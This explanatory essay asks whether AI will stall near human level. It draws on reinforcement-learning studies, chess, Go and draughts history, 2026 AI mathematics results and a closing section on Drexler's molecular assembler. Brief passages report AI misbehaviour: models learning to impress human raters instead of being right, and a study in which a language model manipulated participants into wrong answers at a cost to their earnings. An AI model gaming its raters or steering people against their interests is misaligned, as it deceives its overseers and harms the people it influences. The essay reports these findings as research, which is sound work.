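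Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in 10,000 of a language, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn it. The simplest example of the whole process is a bell curve fitted to *n* numbers. Each generation draws *n* new numbers from the last curve and fits another. The usual fit slightly underestimates the spread, so the expected variance after *t* generations, as a share of the original, is

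$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

With *n* = 100, it falls to 37% after 100 generations and below 1% after 500. If each fit instead uses the original numbers and all those generated since, the expected share is

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{ns^2}\right)$$

which never falls below 98%, however many generations follow. Real language models are far more complicated, but this shows why it matters so much whether generated data replaces human data or adds to it.

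Keeping the human data prevents the collapse, but it doesn't make a model better than its sources. To surpass them, a model has to train on generated data that contains information it didn't already have, such as the results of a program that rejects wrong answers.

### Learning without human games

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, trained entirely on games against itself. It worked like this:

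1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position, it gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It spends most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly or that look good so far, and some on moves it has hardly tried.
3. The program usually plays the move it examined most. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
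4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

A network with search usually plays better than the same network without it, so at every stage the network has a slightly better player to copy. Its mistakes don't build up as they do in model collapse, because the rules give the correct result for every game. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version for Go alone, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Both programs became far stronger than the best human players.

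AlphaZero is strong evidence that a system can pass human level without human examples, at least in a game. It is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier. AlphaZero found its own strategies, but the rules had already divided its world into pieces, squares and legal moves, and Lerchner thinks that making such divisions requires experience. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, could easily play millions of games, and got an undisputed result from each. Few tasks outside games and formal mathematics have all three advantages.

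### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Language models are now trained with part of AlphaZero's method. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Unlike AlphaZero, the model starts from human text. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether the model learns new abilities this way or only gets better at using the ones it gained in pretraining.

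Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that it learns nothing fundamentally new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success is

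$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would usually look incapable if given one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with more attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version in 128 attempts. Yue's team read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. By contrast, training a model to copy a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what it could solve.

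*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) found much the same when it examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including some with more than two operations. Yuan and colleagues also objected that the pass@k result holds only for tasks at which the original model is already fairly good. The objection seems right, and it applies to the 29 school problems. The untrained model solved them about one time in four, so training could add very little except reliability.

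*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026) reports a cleaner test. The researchers trained a model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They used a puzzle in which rules replace short strings with single letters, and the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within a limited amount of output. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit.

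The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had invented shortcuts, such as changing "bae" straight to "a" instead of changing "ae" to "c" and then "bc" to "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step and confirm which shortcuts were valid. A version that only imitated its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off, partly because it also copied the useless steps in those attempts.

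These shortcuts combine rules the model already had, so they aren't new basic concepts. But much human discovery also consists of combining known steps, and the model found these combinations without human examples of them.

### Why the experiments disagree

A common training method, GRPO, explains much of the conflict. It scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. If attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score is

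$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. With one success in four attempts, the success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four fail, every score is set to zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. When Cai and colleagues gave the models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of training, the share rose by 9.8 points, and the models solved 226 of 538 problems that had been out of reach. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that a model can get past its limits alone,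 because a teacher wrote the solutions.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used small models and a text game to measure how rare a success can be before training misses it. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice. When the pretraining games showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned it. When they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer.

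The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A run had an even chance of learning with about 35 such groups and a 90% chance with about 80. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had seemed impossible at 1 in 232. The figure of 35 won't hold for other models, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues make a convincing case that models that seem unable to learn something often haven't tried enough times.

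The number of attempts needed to find a solution may still be impractically large. Suppose a solution takes ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If it first practises on easier problems until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed in 35% of attempts. Abdulsalam's experiment allowed this kind of practice, since 60% of its training problems were easy enough to solve one rule at a time.

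Without such a ladder, knowing the separate skills may not help. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to solve longer chains of algebra problems only if they had already seen some two-part chains. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model that had seen only single-step program examples solved at most 1% of two-step tasks in 64 attempts, even after reinforcement learning. These results appear to conflict with Yuan's.

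*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers the most plausible way to reconcile the conflicting results, arguing that the answer depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes finds whole solutions, training makes it find them reliably. If it has the separate skills but almost never combines them correctly, training may fail until it has seen a few examples that combine them. If it lacks the skills, it needs to learn them first. In Qu's experiments, some models that had mastered every separate skill didn't improve until they had seen a modest number of combined examples.

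So reinforcement learning is limited by what a model occasionally gets right, which isn't necessarily tied to what people can do. This limit moves as the model improves, but progress could still stop at any level if the next success is rare enough, as in Broderick's murky search space. Most of these experiments used small models on puzzles or school and competition mathematics, so they are better evidence of how the limit works than of where the strongest systems will stop. In mathematics, at least, AI systems have already proved things that people had failed to prove for decades.

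### Where nobody can check the answer

Most methods for going beyond imitation require a way to tell good answers from bad ones. *SARL* (2026) calls this requirement a bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

| Way past imitation | What it needs | If nobody can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | People who make different mistakes | Still works, but keeps the mistakes people share |
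| Search | A way to compare options | Only as good as the judge |
| Checkable reward | An automatic test and occasional success | Not available |
| Contact with the world | Results that arrive soon and have a clear cause | Often slow or ambiguous |

A medical diagnosis is hard to check on the day, but a later test or the patient's recovery may show whether it was right, so an AI could learn from many cases. A new constitution is tried once, in one country. Its effects take decades to appear, and historians will disagree about what caused them, so an AI that advises on constitutions has little to learn from except what people have written about the subject.

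Companies can partly fill the gap by training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and using its predictions as the reward. This could take an AI past the people who rate it, because people can often recognise a better essay or plan than they could produce. But the method stops helping when the raters can't tell which of two answers is better, and before then the AI may learn to impress them instead of being right. In these fields, it seems quite plausible that AI will stall somewhat above human performance, at about the limit of human judgement.

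Skills learned on checkable tasks might carry over to other tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned to combine operations in one task could also combine operations in a second task without practising combinations there, as long as it already knew that task's basic operations. This is encouraging, but string puzzles are very different from work such as constitutional law.

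## What AI systems did after reaching human level

In a few fields, AI reached human level long enough ago that we can see whether it then stopped improving. Board games have the longest record, because programs have played people since the 1950s and every game has a clear result.

### Draughts, chess and Go

The first complete chess program ran in about 1957 and played like a beginner, with a rating of about 800, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above both Garry Kasparov's 2851 and the record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. Crossing the human range therefore took about 49 years.

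Programs kept improving afterwards, and the best one stood at 3558 by July 2020. On the way up to Rybka's rating they had gained about 43 points a year, and over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year. Nobody could pick out the year they passed people by looking at the programs' ratings alone. The usual formula for the average score of a player who is *d* points ahead is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

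so a program 676 points above Carlsen's record should score about 98% against him at his best. These ratings are approximate, because the sources for the 1950s are poor and computers now mostly play one another.

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) reports that by October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. That win rate corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months.

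In draughts, by contrast, progress more or less ended in 2007. Arthur Samuel showed a program on television in 1956 that could beat novices. In 1994 a program called Chinook drew six games with the world champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer (AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020)). In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team worked out how either player can force a draw from the opening position. A program that never loses can still learn to set better traps for weak opponents, but it can't do better than draw against a perfect one.

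Chinook never beat Tinsley in a completed match, and nobody can beat perfect play in draughts. AI did stop not far above the best human in this case, but because the game limits how well anyone can play, rather than because better players were hard to build.

| Field | Time to cross the human range | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 38 years, to 1994 | 13 more years of progress, then perfect play |
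| Chess | about 49 years, to 2006 | at least 14 more years of progress |
| Go | over 30 years, to 2017 | a much stronger version within five months |

AI took less time in other fields. According to AI Impacts (2020), it took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the computer game StarCraft, and three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at image classification. These are only a few cases, and the games among them offer unlimited practice and a clear winner, which most work does not.

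### From exam questions to open problems

Mathematics has a similar record, over little more than a year. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

When the math benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 current problems private, so this score means the model solved 40 of those 41.

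Part of the rise is an artefact of errors in the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another 7. Before that, a flawless mathematician could have scored as little as 62%, so the jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to the 83% of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, looks bigger than it was. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see many of the problems, but this doesn't seem to have helped it much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the rest, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained it on the answers.

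These problems already had known solutions, so a perfect score shows that AI can match specialists at a certain kind of question, but not whether it can surpass them. Testing AI on unsolved problems could show whether it does better than specialists.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. By August, an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten more long-open problems (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Each Millennium problem has a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that a suitable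 outside force can drive a fluid, in finite time, to a state where the equations break down.

Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's August announcement did not say how many problems its model had failed to solve. OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was more informative. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the open problems it tried, with hardly any human guidance. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

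Errors like that are much less likely when a computer has checked the proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that by 20 November, several AI results had to be retracted, but none of them had a certificate from the proof checker Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. In its simplest form, it states that the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what you would expect if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, with an error of at most about √*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

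Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt each. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 50 a day would take almost 14 years.

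Volunteers checked it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, and specialists had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
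4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

This settles whether the proof is correct but doesn't explain it. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to distil the ideas and won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct them.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the same thing. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Still, Alpöge's result is better evidence of what an expert and Claude can do together than of what Claude can do alone.

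Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem concerns two ways of getting a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that keeps the number of steps polynomial. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, and theorists have since regarded the question as an easier problem to attempt before P ≠ NP.

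Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least

$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

additions and multiplications for some constant *c*, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. The power of *n* keeps growing, very slowly, so no fixed power is ever enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a little weaker. Both are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes, so a great deal remains unknown about how hard the permanent is.

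AI now also contributes to academic work outside the companies. Three computer scientists found a method for the minimum spanning tree problem, a classic problem of connecting all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked and simplified the proof themselves.

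People had also tried for some time to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which AI proved earlier in November. Aaronson, its co-author, wrote in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong (Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The theorem rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

### Ceilings that belong to the problem

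Two results from 24 November resemble the end of progress in draughts. One concerns multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The work grows as *n* to some power ω, which is 3 for the method taught in schools. Volker Strassen lowered ω to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the November proof shows nobody can go lower. He had not expected a limit above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

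The other concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about *N* log *N* steps for *N* measurements. OpenAI proved that the minimum for methods that only add and rescale numbers is about *N* times the square root of log *N*.

In both cases people had already come fairly close to the limit. Ignoring constants, the optimal Fourier method is four or five times faster for a million measurements. For tables with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 makes the calculation about three times faster. If most valuable problems were like these, even a vastly superior mind would find little to improve, but these limits apply only to particular tasks. A mind that can prove where the limits are has also done something people failed to do in half a century of trying.

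### How often does AI succeed?

Famous successes are a biased sample, because people rarely announce failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fairer test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and counted only solutions that passed a check in Lean.

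GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought Astra's total to five and raised the cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts at the remaining 63 problems.

Having to write the proof in Lean makes the test harder. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. On some of the problems it failed, Astra may have had a good argument but not enough time to translate it into Lean.

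Mathematicians had solved none of the problems in this test, so a score of 3% is better than it looks beside 97.6%. A fair comparison of AI with mathematicians would also need a list of problems that people have solved and AI couldn't. AI has clearly passed human level at proving some kinds of theorem, but it is much less clear whether it is better than the best mathematicians at mathematics as a whole, including choosing what to prove. The 3% is probably also out of date, because the models that proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP came after this test.

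### Codes, physics and unfamiliar games

Cryptographers test a code by trying to break it, so experts have usually spent years attacking any serious candidate before an AI tries. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

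Halving a scheme's strength in bits makes it far more than twice as easy to attack, because a strength of *b* bits means that an attacker needs about 2ᵇ steps. A fall from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Willison puts the cost of Anthropic's cryptographic work at $100,000. He also quotes a prompt in which a person told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", so a person was still setting the standard for which results were worth finding.

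The evidence on breaking into software is more mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, but only 39% on a version OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5% on the same two tests. Either the new flaws are harder to exploit or the models had seen material about the old ones, and either way the perfect score overstates what Astra can do. Astra still did much better than Sol on the recent flaws.

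In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Its score is about as high as this kind of test can measure, because people wrote the answers and a model better than they are will sometimes be marked wrong when it is right. Each problem was well defined, so the test does not cover deciding what to calculate.

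ARC-AGI-3 requires less knowledge and puts a model in small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% when the software around it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The median person is a much lower bar than a champion, so these results are evidence that AI reached ordinary human level at learning new games, but they provide little evidence about what comes after.

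### Uneven gains

Most of the results so far come from tasks whose answers can be checked. OpenAI's announcement of Astra also includes other kinds of tests, and the new model improved on the last one unevenly. The table lists selected results and the share of the older model's errors that the newer one removed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
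| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| OpenAI's design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

On this test, scores rose sharply in mathematics but barely changed in design and medicine. Programming scores also barely changed, even though programs are easy to check, so the results suggest, but don't clearly show, that AI improves faster where answers are easy to check. None of these results includes a human score for comparison, so 60% in biology could be above or below what a good biologist would score.

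AI does worse than people on TASTE. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

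With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The gap to 77% is more than three times that, so the models do seem to be worse than people at this. The ranking among models is much less reliable, and the best one may have done only slightly better than chance. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever they were wrong. That can't explain these low scores, because such a model should still agree with experts much more often than chance would predict.

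Models that can prove theorems nobody else could prove are poor at predicting which safety research experts will value. This is probably the best example of AI performing below human level at a kind of thinking that matters for Broderick's argument. For machines to find a better design for a mind, people or machines must choose which ideas to pursue, because testing them all can be too slow or expensive.

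### Is there room above people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different explanation for why AI might not pull far ahead of people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that chess is unusual, and that some other tasks involve so much chance that nobody can do much better than people already do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

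A common way of scoring forecasts makes the idea precise. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the Brier score is the square of the difference between *p* and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the event's real chance was *q*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Skill can reduce only the second term on the right. The first term is irreducible at any level of intelligence. For a fair coin, it is 0.25.

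The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares models with superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. A tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull clearly ahead.

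We can't tell from the score whether superforecasters are near the limit. If every event had about a 91% chance of going one way, 0.081 would be the best achievable score. If the events were more predictable than that, there would be room to improve. How predictable an event is also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election can look like a coin toss to somebody who has read only the national polls, but fairly predictable to somebody who has also read every local newspaper. An AI can read far more than any person, so it may be able to remove some of the uncertainty that people can't. It probably can't do this for events that depend on one person's last-minute decision.

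The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paid people for correct quiz answers while either a language model or a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to influence them. The model was better than the human persuaders at steering people towards correct answers and also towards wrong ones, which reduced their earnings. This task is close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and the model is now well out of date.

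However, the persuaders were ordinary participants rather than professional negotiators or con artists, and the stakes were only a small bonus. Getting someone to empty their bank account is very different. The concept of irreducible error also fits persuasion less well than forecasting. People's resistance to a message isn't random like a coin toss, and a persuader who knows each listener better could overcome it. I would put more weight on the argument about forecasting.

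Kapoor and Narayanan have since shifted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training that mostly rewards checkable answers would probably produce such a gap even if people were not near any limit. The gap could close if somebody found a good way to train AI on open-ended work, but irreducible uncertainty would remain.

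The events of late 2026 support them up to a point. Between August and November, AI went from producing a few notable results in mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis, while scores on TASTE did not rise. But the gap is hard to measure, because progress on open-ended tasks is harder to detect than progress in mathematics. It took a day to confirm that 17 million lines of code prove the Riemann hypothesis. Finding out whether a model chooses better research projects than an expert does would require funding both sets of projects and waiting several years for the results.

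Three months without improvement on one small test isn't a stall. Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, and for most of that time any strong club player could have correctly pointed out how little the programs understood of the game.

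## The molecular assembler: the proposal and the objections

Nanotechnology could stall regardless of what happens to AI. Broderick's last technical argument is that it might get as far as MEMS, which have micrometre-sized moving parts, and never reach the assembler. A micrometre is about 6,500 times the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, so these parts are far larger than those an assembler would need. The stall would be permanent only if physics or chemistry ruled out the assembler.

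### Drexler's design

The American engineer Eric Drexler outlined the idea in a 1981 paper. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made it famous. He worked out a detailed design in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis.

Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random, which works only if the molecules react mostly in the right places. Drexler instead proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a mechanical arm would press a reactive fragment against a chosen spot until a bond formed, then fetch another.

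*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) includes Drexler's example of a reaction that deposits carbon. A tool on the end of the assembler's arm holds a carbon atom by a double bond. The arm pushes the atom into a strained bond on the object under construction, where it attaches. The arm then twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the atom behind.

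The arm has to be very stiff, so Drexler favoured materials like diamond. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the idea's main advocates, describe the arm in *Nanosystems* as 100 nanometres long and 30 wide. It has about 4 million atoms in 49 parts, not counting its base, controls and power supply, and it works in a vacuum at room temperature.

Small arms would make small blocks, larger arms would join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on up to the finished product. Drexler called this convergent assembly. If each stage joins a thousand pieces, ten stages can handle 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, atoms, which is more than the roughly 10²⁸ in a car. The factory in *Nanosystems* has ten stages. By Freitas and Merkle's account, it would take in small organic molecules and make a 1-kilogram product in about an hour. The factory would also weigh about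 a kilogram, so if it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

### Why copying matters

A single assembler would be too slow to be of much use. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to assemble that kilogram.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine that could copy itself. He thought it would need fewer than 150 million atoms but assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would make a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Freitas and Merkle quote his calculation that one such machine would multiply to more than 68 billion in ten hours.

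A billion carbon atoms weigh about 0.02 picograms (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), so 50 of these machines weigh one picogram. To get from there to a kilogram, they have to multiply by 10¹⁵, and the number of doublings is

$$\log_2 10^{15} \approx 49.8$$

Fifty doublings at 1,000 seconds each take about 14 hours. Even if each doubling took a week, they would take less than a year. The size of the first batch hardly matters, because starting with a thousandth as much adds only ten doublings. But growth would slow once the machines needed energy and raw materials faster than anyone could supply them.

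Copying is also the reason to expect cheap products. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares them to potatoes, which have an intricate molecular structure but cost very little because they grow from other potatoes.

Bacteria already copy themselves about as fast as Drexler's machine would, so molecular machinery can clearly replicate this quickly. An assembler would be new because of what it could make. Drexler later dropped the free-floating replicators, and in 2003 he described only factories, with no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

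### How accurately can a tiny arm point?

Heat makes everything vibrate, and the tip of a molecular arm would vibrate too. The arm acts like a spring of stiffness $k_s$, and at temperature *T* the average energy stored in the spring is half of $k_B T$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}k_s\langle x^2\rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}k_B T \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}}$$

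This is the formula in Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. A plausible stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, which means that a sideways push of a billionth of a newton moves the tip by 0.1 nanometres. Scanning probe microscopes, which use a very sharp tip to image and move single atoms, can be this stiff. At room temperature, $k_B T$ is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so

$$x_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{4.1\times10^{-21}}{10}} \approx 2\times10^{-11}\ \text{metres}$$

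or 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the tip typically strays by about 13% of a bond length.

A typical error this small isn't enough, because the arm has to succeed billions of times in a row. The atoms in the top layer of a diamond are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tip that strays more than 0.125 nanometres towards a neighbour is closer to the wrong atom. The table shows how often this happens if the tip's position follows a bell curve.

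| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement | Share of a bond length | Chance of straying over 0.125 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 nanometres | 42% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.020 nanometres | 13% | 7 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.014 nanometres | 9% | 3 in a billion billion |

An arm with a stiffness of 1 would misplace 50 million atoms in each billion-atom machine. At a stiffness of 10, about half of the machines would have every atom in the right place, and at 20, practically all would. Drexler designed short, thick arms because small changes in stiffness greatly change the error rate.

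Drexler estimated the error rate at one in 10¹⁵ in *Nanosystems* and one in a trillion in a popular book of 1991. He wrote in the latter that large products might have "just a few atoms out of place", which is too optimistic, because at one error in a trillion a kilogram of carbon would have about 50 trillion errors. But these would affect only a tiny share of the atoms, and a factory that builds in stages can throw away faulty blocks before joining them.

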